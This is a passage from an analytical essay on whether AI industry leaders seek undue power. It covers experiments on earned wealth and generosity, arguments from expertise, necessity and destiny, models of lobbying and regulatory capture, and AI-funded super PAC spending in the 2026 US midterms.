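| Nobody | 35% | 26% | 11% |
| The dictator | No cases | 100% | 100% |
| The recipient | 38% | 3% | 0% |

Every dictator who had done the work kept everything. But when the recipient had earned $40, every dictator gave something and 63 per cent gave away more than half, although they could have taken it all. The students seem to have judged what others deserved by the same rule they applied to themselves. For AI, this suggests that leaders might share more if they thought the public had helped to earn the gains.

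Winning by luck, by contrast, made people more generous in *Influences of a Luck Game on Offers in Ultimatum and Dictator Games*. Dictators whose money had doubled by chance gave away about 37 per cent, against 27 per cent for those whose money had not changed. So coming out ahead does not by itself make people stingy, and they seem to need a reason to think they deserved it.

People give less on average when they have earned the money, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Exploring the Effects of Working for Endowments on Behaviour* (Harrison and El Mouden, 2011), but the paper's own experiment found no such effect. It assigned 90 people at Oxford either to receive money free or to earn it by packing laboratory boxes or holding a painful squat, and then let them donate to Oxfam. The workers gave the same proportion as the others, even though more than half of them felt that they had earned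 the money. This may be because the recipient was a charity. It may also matter that packing boxes doesn't make people feel cleverer, whereas an exam ranks them by ability. If so, the exam is the closer model for a technology company.

### Do wealth and power make people selfish?

Rich people seem to accept more inequality than others do. In *Wealthy Americans and Redistribution*, Alain Cohn and colleagues (2023) asked Americans from the richest 5 per cent and from the rest of the population to divide earnings between two other people. The rich chose more unequal divisions, although their own money was not at stake. People who had become wealthy during their lives accounted for most of the gap, while those born into wealth divided the earnings much as everyone else did. This fits the experiments on earned money quite well.

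The evidence that wealth makes people behave badly is much weaker. In a well-known 2012 paper, *Higher Social Class Predicts Increased Unethical Behavior*, Paul Piff and colleagues reported that drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off other drivers and pedestrians. Two years earlier, Piff's group had reported that poorer people were more generous. Angelos Stamos and colleagues (2020) repeated two of the generosity experiments, with their methods registered in advance, and found no link between social class and giving. Martin Korndörfer and colleagues (2015) analysed large representative surveys and found that people of higher social class were, if anything, more likely to donate and volunteer.

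A field experiment also supports this. James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop (2021) delivered envelopes addressed to someone else, some with visible cash, to rich and poor households in a Dutch city. The rich households returned more of them. The researchers attributed the difference to the financial pressure on poor households and found no sign that rich and poor people differed in their underlying honesty.

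Power may be more corrupting than money. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let some participants, the leaders, set pay for themselves and their group. Leaders could earn more by choosing options that left the group as a whole worse off. Those with more followers or more options did this more often. People who scored as honest on a separate test behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

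None of these participants ran a company. A student who keeps $40 makes one private decision about a stranger, while a chief executive answers to investors and staff and works under public scrutiny. Since anonymity had such a large effect in the laboratory, this scrutiny probably restrains leaders, at least in decisions outsiders can see. But people who reach the top of an AI company may have more faith in their own judgement than the average student.

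The dictator game also measures whether people share money, whereas the worry about AI is mostly about whether they share decisions. Anthropic's founders, for example, pledged most of their equity to charity but kept the deciding vote. They would score as extraordinarily generous in a dictator game, which would not measure the control they kept. The experiments do support the modest claim that ordinary people who do well in a test of ability often feel free to keep what it brings them, so leaders need not be unusually greedy to feel entitled.

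### Expertise: "we understand it best"

The case for rule by experts goes back at least to Plato, who compared a democracy to a ship on which quarrelling sailors ignore the one person who can navigate. In *Can Elite Rule Be Reconciled with Democracy?*, McManus (2026) follows the dispute from Plato to Curtis Yarvin, a present-day American critic of democracy. Applied to AI, the argument is that developers know the most about the technology, that those who know the most will make the best decisions, and that those who would make the best decisions have the right to decide.

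The argument holds for some questions. Whether a model can help an amateur break into a power station is a technical matter, and legislators would be foolish to ignore the engineers. But the navigator in Plato's story knows how to reach a port, not which port the passengers want. Questions such as how much unemployment to accept for faster growth, or whether the police should have a tool for tracking everyone, also depend on what people want. AI engineers have no special knowledge of the answers and often have a financial interest in some of them.

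The last premise is weaker still. The philosopher David Estlund objects to it in *Democratic Authority* (2008) by asking the would-be expert ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A patient can refuse an operation even when the doctor knows it is needed.

Some leaders of technology companies agree. Alex Karp is the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and governments. In the company's 2020 filing for its stock market listing, he wrote that Silicon Valley's engineers may know more than most people about software, but that they do not know more about "how society should be organized or what justice requires".

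Even developers' technical knowledge has limits. Dario Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He meant that engineers can train a model without being able to trace why it gives a particular answer. Developers still know far more than the public does, and much of what they know is secret, partly by their own choice. Their advantage is a better argument for letting inspectors in than for leaving developers in charge. The UK's AI Security Institute has shown that a government can hire people able to test frontier models.

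### Necessity: "better us than someone worse"

Sam Altman's 2015 email about developing powerful AI before Google was an early version of the argument that careful people should build dangerous AI before careless people do. OpenAI included this argument in its 2018 Charter, which states that the company "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AI affects society. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic calls its own position "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, the world is better off with safety-focused developers in the lead. Anthropic also concedes that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably be developing AI quite differently.

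Karp makes the argument about countries. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), he and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska write that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about military technology. They conclude that Silicon Valley's engineers have "an affirmative obligation to participate in the defense of the nation". An obligation to serve can fit Karp's earlier view that engineers should not settle moral questions for everyone. But he and Zamiska also want the engineering elite to help articulate the national project, meaning what the country values and stands for, which goes well beyond building what elected officials order.

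Unlike the argument from desert, the argument from necessity is about consequences, so one can write down what would have to be true. Let *d* be the amount by which a careful developer's entry lowers the probability that a careless one leads the field. Let *H* be the expected harm if a careless developer leads and *h* the expected harm if a careful one does. Finally, let *R* be the extra harm that comes from adding another competitor to the race. Joining reduces the total harm only if

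d · (H − h) > R.

Suppose a careless leader would cause 10 units of harm and a careful one would cause 6, and that a careful developer joining the race lowers the chance of a careless leader by 25 percentage points. Joining then prevents 0.25 × 4 = 1 unit of harm. If the extra competition makes everyone cut corners on testing, and this causes more than 1 unit of harm, the careful developer has made the world worse by joining.

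Nobody can measure these quantities, and each developer has a motive to think well of itself and badly of its rivals. There is some reason to think *R* is large. Fear of Google led to the founding of OpenAI. Former OpenAI staff who disagreed with its direction then founded Anthropic, and Musk started xAI as an alternative to the existing companies. Fear of a worse developer has thus helped create several of the competitors that each company now cites as a reason to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) modelled such a race and found that adding teams can make it more dangerous. This result depends on how far risk-taking, rather than skill, decides who wins.

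However, a careful developer can influence its rivals as well as race them. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within a year. If rivals copy precautions they would otherwise have skipped, *h* and *H* both fall, a benefit the simple inequality leaves out. It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without Anthropic.

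Projects justified as necessary also often continue after the justification is gone. Many of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb joined the project because they feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had established that Germany was far from building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat left the laboratory at Los Alamos for that reason, but almost all his colleagues stayed.

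Even where the inequality holds, it is a reason to build the system, but not to decide alone how to use it. A developer that really fears worse developers should want rules that bind everyone, itself included, because those rules would also restrain its rivals. In this spirit, OpenAI's Charter promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it. But OpenAI decides whether a rival meets that description, and it has never announced that one does.

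### Destiny: "it is coming and it is good"

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the web browser company Netscape and now runs a large venture capital firm, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He writes that a "techno-capital machine" of markets and innovation "spirals continuously upward", and that slowing AI will cost lives. He calls deaths that AI could have prevented, had others not held it back, "a form of murder".

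The argument from destiny depends on three premises: that technology is taking humanity somewhere good, that certain people are leading it there, and that anyone who obstructs them has lost the right to be heard. Long-run improvements in health and income give the first premise some support, but they do not show that every technology contributes to them. The manifesto's charge of murder has the same effect as the third premise, because it treats people who want to delay an AI system as killers whose reasons need not be weighed.

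Yet delay can also save lives, for example when a regulator keeps an unsafe drug off the market, so its effect depends on the case. Arguing that progress is inevitable does not help either, because Andreessen would not need to protect it from regulators if it were unstoppable. If people can stop it, they can reasonably ask who gets to choose.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, offer an account of where such ideas come from. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they group seven movements under one acronym:

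- transhumanism, which hopes to improve human beings through technology
- extropianism, an early and very optimistic branch of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, the expectation of a runaway growth in machine intelligence
- cosmism, which looks forward to spreading intelligence through space
- rationalism, here the online community devoted to better reasoning
- effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with the available evidence and money
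- longtermism, which gives great weight to people in the distant future

Gebru and Torres argue that the seven ideologies share founders and members, and that they descend from twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. They think the promise of utopia and the threat of extinction both give wealthy people an excuse to build AGI while neglecting people whom AI harms today. On their view, those who want to speed AI up and those who fear it will kill everyone belong to the same movement. Separately from this history, they argue that a system meant to do everything has no defined use, so nobody can properly test whether it is safe.

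Critics mostly object to the grouping. Ozy Brennan, writing in the magazine *Asterisk*, which has ties to effective altruism, argues that Gebru and Torres treat quite different philosophies as one movement and take thought experiments out of context. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes called the idea a left-wing conspiracy theory that joins incompatible doctrines. The philosopher Seth Lazar calls it highly polemical and says it leaves out many other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that what counts as polemical depends on the reader.

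Brennan and Lazar seem right about the bundle, since an effective altruist who buys mosquito nets and an investor who wants to abolish AI regulation may disagree about nearly everything that matters here. A doctrine's origin also doesn't show that it is false. But Gebru and Torres identify a real danger, which is that someone who judges projects by the expected number of future lives can dismiss almost any demand for consent. Suppose the future could contain 10¹⁵ people, and a project would raise the chance of their existing by one in a million. The project is then worth a billion lives in expectation, and the objections of a few million people alive today count for very little in comparison.

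However, the arithmetic would equally support a government that banned frontier AI to prevent extinction, so it is no particular reason to trust AI executives. Bostrom, whom Gebru and Torres count among the leading figures of the bundle, made a similar calculation in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and concluded that safety matters far more than speed.

### What they wrote and what critics think they want

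Critics often infer a motive from a text without saying that they are inferring it. Kurz reads Andreessen as casting technologists as "messiahs" and leaving government no function in the future. Andreessen's manifesto supports part of this reading, since it treats trust and safety, risk management and social responsibility as enemy ideas. But it also lists monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture among the enemies, says that his enemies are bad ideas rather than bad people, and calls for strong liberal democracies. It attacks experts who are "unelected, and unaccountable". Andreessen writes that almost nobody should be able to stop technologists, which in practice would leave many public decisions in their hands, though he never writes that they should govern.

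Other critics don't rely on texts at all. Joel Kotkin, in spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026), writes that technology "oligarchs" fear a strong executive because it could hamper their "drive for supreme power". He may be right about some of them, but his evidence is the size and reach of their companies, which shows what the leaders could do rather than what they want. El HuffPost reports Kurz's claim that many of these leaders do not see democracy as a legitimate limit on their power. That claim has the same weakness.

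A leader's sincerity is hard to judge from outside, and it matters less than critics tend to assume. A leader who sincerely believes that only his company can be trusted may resist outside control more stubbornly than one who only wants to be rich, because the second can be bought off. Conduct is a better guide than manifestos or critics' guesses, and the amount these companies and their owners spend to influence the law is one of the easiest parts of it to check.

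## How AI money influences lawmakers and elections

Two political networks with backing from the AI industry spent about $117 million on the 2026 US midterm elections, according to Bloomberg figures reported by NDTV Profit. One wanted light regulation of AI and the other wanted stricter rules. Most of this spending is on the public record, but its effect is much harder to establish because donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them.

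### Why small groups out-organise large ones

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group with a lot at stake usually out-organises a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost ten AI companies $10 billion in total, an average of $1 billion each, and give the American public benefits worth $15 billion. An average company would come out ahead by paying for a $50 million lobbying campaign alone if the campaign lowered the rule's chance of passing by more than five percentage points.

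The public's $15 billion comes to about $44 a person. Few people will read a bill or go to a hearing for $44, and those who stay at home get the same benefit if the rule passes. Olson thought that large groups could overcome this free-riding only by compelling people to contribute or by offering members something that outsiders can't get, such as a trade union's legal help.

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules or regulators to serve its own interests. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

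Olson's theory underestimates people who act out of conviction or anger. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. But the neighbours of a planned data centre may fit the theory better than they seem to, since they are a fairly small group with their own electricity bills to worry about.

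### What it costs to block a good rule

The economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman put a price on this kind of influence in *Protection for Sale* (1994), a model of how governments set tariffs. In the model, a government chooses the policy that maximises

G = C + a · W.

*C* stands for the lobbies' contributions and *W* for the welfare of everyone in the country, including the lobbies' own members. The number *a* is how much the government values a dollar of public welfare compared with a dollar of contributions. A government with *a* = 0 cares only about contributions, and one with a very high *a* is nearly impossible to buy.

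Take the safety rule again. It costs firms $10 billion and gives the public $15 billion, so blocking it makes the country $5 billion worse off. The government will block it only if the firms pay more than *a* × $5 billion. The firms will pay at most $10 billion, because that is what the rule would cost them. A deal is therefore possible whenever

5a < 10, which means a < 2.

If *a* is 1, the firms could kill the rule for slightly over $5 billion and come out almost $5 billion ahead. If *a* is 3, the government would want $15 billion and the firms would give up.

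If the public could organise too, it would pay up to $15 billion to keep the rule, more than the firms would pay to block it, and the rule would survive whatever the value of *a*. So the harm in this model occurs because the firms are organised and the public is not, which is the situation Olson described.

Economists have estimated *a* from real policies, and it seems to be far above 2. Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi (1999) fitted the model to American trade barriers from 1983 and got values of roughly 50 to 70. Kishore Gawande and Usree Bandyopadhyay (2000) also used 1983 data and got a value above 3,000. With *a* at 50, the firms in the example would have to pay $250 billion to save $10 billion. They could profitably block only a rule that did almost as much harm as good, with a net benefit to the country of less than $0.2 billion.

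These estimates are only slightly reassuring. They are based on tariffs and quotas, which governments had a century of experience with, and they differ enough to suggest that the method isn't precise. The model also assumes that the government knows what each policy is worth. If a lobby persuades officials that the safety rule will bring only $8 billion in benefits, it doesn't need to pay them anything, because blocking the rule then looks like the responsible choice.

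### Why there is so little money in politics

In 1972, the economist Gordon Tullock asked why companies didn't spend far more on politics if they could buy policies worth billions. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder returned to the question in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). They estimated that all campaign spending in the 2000 American elections came to about $3 billion, when the federal government was spending nearly $2 trillion a year. They also reviewed about 40 studies of whether contributions change how members of Congress vote. In three out of four, contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to have the opposite of the expected effect. They concluded that most donors give because they enjoy taking part in politics, and that contributions are a poor investment.

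One reply is that donors buy access to politicians, not their votes. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) tested this with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings between its members and their representatives. All the members had donated to campaigns, but the organisation mentioned this in only some of the requests, chosen at random. Senior officials attended three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors.

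Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan (2013) suggest instead that a lobby can get its way by threatening to fund a politician's opponent. If the threat works, the lobby never spends the money and no study of contributions will find it, which makes the theory hard to test. If the theory is right, a large, unspent fund would be more useful to a lobby than a long list of donations.

Companies also pay lobbyists to make their case directly to officials. Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported roughly $3 million each. OpenAI had reported $260,000 in 2023. These sums are small for companies of this size, and far less than the two AI networks spent on the midterms.

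### How companies shape the rules without paying politicians

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count industry influence on policymakers as regulatory capture only if the resulting policy harms the public interest. They interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy from universities, government and civil society about which channels of influence the AI industry was using.

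Agenda-setting, or deciding what a debate is about, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Interviewees said that companies kept telling policymakers that regulation would make America lose a race with China. Companies also published their own safety policies, which could become the template for the law. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023.

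Academic capture came up in ten interviews. University researchers often need a company's money or computers to study large models, which gives the company some say in what they study. One interviewee said that when they asked a group of critics of corporate influence at an AI ethics conference how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, a large share had.

Nine interviews covered the control of information, such as OpenAI publishing less about GPT-4 than it had about earlier models. Officials who can't see how a system works have to rely on its maker's account of it. People who fear elite control have good reason to worry about this channel of influence, because it turns the companies' superior knowledge of AI into an advantage in writing the rules for it.

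Only four experts thought donations were an important channel, and one more expected them to become one. The interviews took place before the AI industry had its own large election funds. Most experts did not think the industry had captured US policy, though many found its influence worryingly high. Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, so the counts show what informed people worried about in 2024 but can't measure how well each channel works.

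Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reach a harsher verdict in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They identified 27 patterns of capture and looked for them in 100 articles about the European Union's AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. They found 249 cases, many of which involved claims that regulation stifles innovation. The total shows that such claims are common, but someone can sincerely believe that a rule will stifle innovation, and may be right. Counting the claim as capture therefore assumes part of what needs proving.

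### A French start-up and the EU AI Act

With the AI Act, one can trace a company's request through to the law. Cédric O was France's minister for digital affairs until 2022 and was known as a critic of the technology industry. In 2023 he helped found Mistral, a French AI developer. The European Parliament had just voted to put binding duties on the makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that Mistral meant to build. Wei and colleagues report that two interviewees independently brought up his lobbying for a provision that would have exempted Mistral.

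In November 2023, a few weeks before the final negotiations, the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Parliament refused, and the two sides compromised in December. Every developer of a general-purpose model must provide some documentation, and stricter duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of smaller open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are exempt from some of the documentation requirements.

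Mistral therefore got part of what it wanted. It is unclear how much of this was O's doing, because the French government wanted a national AI champion and might have taken the same position without him. Other developers also lobbied. OpenAI had sent European regulators a white paper arguing for a narrow reading of when general-purpose AI counts as high-risk, according to *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023).

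### One national rule or fifty

In the United States, the main dispute is about preemption, which means overriding state laws with a single federal rule or a federal ban on state rules. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so states have written their own. In a 2025 analysis, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced that year and 131 enacted.

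The industry's best-known attempt to stop state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium, which its supporters put into a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Republicans in Congress tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

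In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a compromise that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and would stop states from adding new requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

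After the midterms, Trahan began to rewrite the bill so that it would set a floor, leaving stronger state laws in force. If federal law gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident and one state gave them three, the deadline in that state would be three days under a floor but 15 under full preemption. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

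The case for preemption is sensible. Matt Schruers, who runs the CCIA, points to states that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. He argues that conflicting rules burden small businesses most. His group also claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but that figure depends on the group's assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

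Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, says states acted because Congress did not. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Governors of both parties want the federal government to handle national and international risks and leave states room to govern how people use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

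A single strong rule could serve both companies and the public. The 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules for ten years with no federal safety rules to replace them, so it looks much more like an industry protecting itself. The FRONTIER Act at least offers the public something in return.

The industry has done better outside Congress, though not in every state. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled. A privacy group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) said the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". That spring, the CCIA, a tech trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

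### Leading the Future against Public First

Both sides of this argument set up super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not donate to candidates or coordinate with them. They copied the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC, Fairshake, spent heavily in 2024 to oppose the industry's critics and support its allies in both parties.

The political group Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation under one national rulebook. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The group says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). It has one arm for Democrats, one for Republicans, and a nonprofit that can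 run issue ads without naming its donors.

Public First, led by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, followed a few months later to oppose it and push for stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept (Sledge, 2026), reports that Anthropic gave millions more to a connected nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, since a gift that pays for other work can free up money for campaigns.

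Outsiders can't see all the money on either side. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's frontier AI safety law. He lost a Democratic primary for Congress to Micah Lasher in June 2026, after Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

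The side that spent less won, so money can't fully explain what people often call the AI industry's great victory of the year. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future removed an opponent without electing an ally. It may still have made other lawmakers more careful. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that Sacha Haworth, who runs a group critical of the technology industry, told WIRED that the network wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers so that they would not take political risks.

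The victory came with a backlash. OpenAI's employees protested so strongly that Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, said he would not give again. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

In the general election, two committees with ties to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, though Bloomberg puts the figure at a little over $4.1 million. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the race, although Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024.

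Some Democrats concluded that AI money had become a political liability. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped to shape key races. In an exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres had been a major or crucial factor in their choice. But Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, in a swing that reached many places where no AI group had spent much, so Graham might have lost anyway.

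### Why the published counts differ

News organisations have published figures for this spending that seem to contradict one another. They measured different things.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, in NDTV Profit | All midterm spending by Leading the Future | At least $54 million |
| Bloomberg, in NDTV Profit | All midterm spending by Public First, by its own numbers | More than $63 million |
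| The Intercept, in Sledge | Spending by both networks in the primaries | $50.7 million |
| The Intercept, in Sledge | Share of direct spending on contested general-election races, up to late October | 5% |
| Tech Influence Watch, in Stan | Spending by all AI super PACs on 68 seats in Congress | $79 million |

Bloomberg's totals cover more spending. They include more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race, and probably issue advertising and payments to other groups. Public First gave $3 million to a committee that supported Scott Wiener, a candidate in California, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. A count of direct spending on candidates would leave out that transfer. The Intercept also published its analysis five days before the election, so it missed spending in the final days.

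Bloomberg reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided at the time of its count. This is consistent with The Intercept's 5 per cent, which is based on dollars rather than candidates. The two networks had spent most of their money in the primaries. By 26 October, Leading the Future had put only $7.4 million into the general election, mostly in seats its candidates were almost certain to win.

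### What 41 wins out of 48 are worth

To judge whether money won an election, one has to know how likely the candidate was to win without it. Write *pᵢ* for that chance for candidate *i*. With no effect from the money at all, the expected number of wins is the sum of all the *pᵢ*. Suppose that 38 of the 48 candidates were in safe seats with a 97 per cent chance each, and ten were in even contests. The expected number of wins is

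38 × 0.97 + 10 × 0.5 ≈ 41.9.

A network could have won about 42 races even if its spending had changed no results. The split between safe and close seats is invented, but it shows why a win rate of 85 per cent is weak evidence that the spending worked. Public First won ten of its 17 races, or 59 per cent, but that doesn't show it was less effective, since it may have chosen harder races.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes a tactic it calls "back the winners", in which a lobby makes small donations to candidates who are sure to win. The donations build loyalty and make the lobby look powerful. White found the tactic in 2024, when 27 of the 39 candidates endorsed by a crypto advocacy group already had at least a 90 per cent chance of winning.

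By White's count, crypto and AI groups lost nine of the 12 competitive 2026 races that had a result by the next morning. They spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But most of the losing money was crypto's, and more than $64 million of it went into a failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate in Ohio. Groups close to Leading the Future spent heavily in only one of the nine lost races, South Carolina.

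Two Republicans who had each received more than $500,000 from Leading the Future, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, also lost. Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat the group had supported in his primary, kept his seat. Because Democrats won nearly everywhere that year, the three Republican losses and one Democratic win are very weak evidence for or against the money having an effect.

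A fairer test compares repeated races between the same two candidates, since their talents and the district stay roughly the same. Steven Levitt (1994) did this for the US House and found that an extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, changed a candidate's vote share by less than a third of a percentage point. Money probably matters more in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates and can't go by party. Leading the Future gave a similar reason for concentrating on primaries.

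The two networks also accounted for a small part of what people in the AI industry spent. Musk put more than $445 million into the election. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in all, mostly to Republicans (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). None of these donors gave only because of AI, but a politician who owes a seat to one of them may listen to that donor on AI. Spending totals also leave out anything an AI system might tell voters about its owner's favourite candidate.

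### Whether money buys policy

Leading the Future backs candidates to influence AI policy, but the politicians it has helped have not always sided with it. It spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the network's donors opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the candidates it helped most, has called for federal guardrails.

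The usual source of evidence covering more than one industry is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they supported a specific change in national policy. For each question, they estimated the views of people with middle incomes and people at the 90th income percentile. They also recorded which of 43 powerful interest groups supported or opposed the change, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

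The views of all three groups seemed to predict policy when taken separately. Gilens and Page then put them into one statistical model to estimate the effect of each group's views while holding the others' constant. An effect of 1 would mean that a policy goes from certain failure to certain adoption as a group's support rises from its lowest level to its highest.

| Whose views | Effect on its own | Effect with the others held constant |
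|---|---|---|
| Middle-income citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The effect of middle-income citizens almost disappeared. The government adopted a change about 18 per cent of the time when one in five affluent people supported it, and about 45 per cent of the time when four in five did. Business groups had nearly twice the influence of mass-membership groups.

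Omar Bashir (2015) objected that the model explains only about 7 per cent of the variation in what the government did, and that its method would tend to understate ordinary people's influence even if it were large. The views of middle-income and affluent people are so similar that they are hard to separate statistically. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about nine in ten of the policies. On the 185 policies where they disagreed, affluent people got their way 53 per cent of the time and middle-income people 47 per cent.

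Gilens and Page can answer that getting what you want because richer people also want it is a poor substitute for influence, since it would fail when interests diverge. But a result of 53 to 47 is far from oligarchy, and the study is weaker evidence about AI than people who quote it tend to think. Households at the 90th percentile were those of comfortable professionals, not the owners of AI companies. The data also end eight years before super PACs existed, and they measure people's preferences rather than their political spending.

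The study's most useful finding here may be that even when four in five middle-income Americans wanted a change, they got it less than half the time. American law-making favours those who oppose change. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so after the midterms the Democrats will still need four Republicans, and the president can veto what they pass. Leading the Future can therefore lose many elections and still help to stop a law. It has been much less successful at passing one, since preemption also needs a statute.

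Personal access to a president avoids most of these obstacles. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that this followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had built a close relationship with Trump. The timing suggests that the lobbying influenced the decision, but officials may have had their own reasons. The gain was also limited, because none of the approved chips had shipped by May 2026 and members of both parties now want a stricter law on chip exports.

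### Whether safety rules favour the companies that ask for them

Leading the Future's supporters say that Public First is the real case of regulatory capture. Their argument goes back to George Stigler (1971), who held that established firms often want regulation because it keeps out newcomers. If a safety law cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $40 billion in revenue would lose 0.05% of it, while a start-up with $40 million would lose half. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

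It is reasonable to suspect that AI companies support regulation that favors them. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, which then had the best-known AI model, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) studied the six hearings on AI oversight that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Only 21 people testified across the six hearings, so each had an unusual chance to shape the debate. One expert told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because this costs them nothing and forces their competitors to match it. Anthropic, for example, would benefit from a law based on its existing safety practices.

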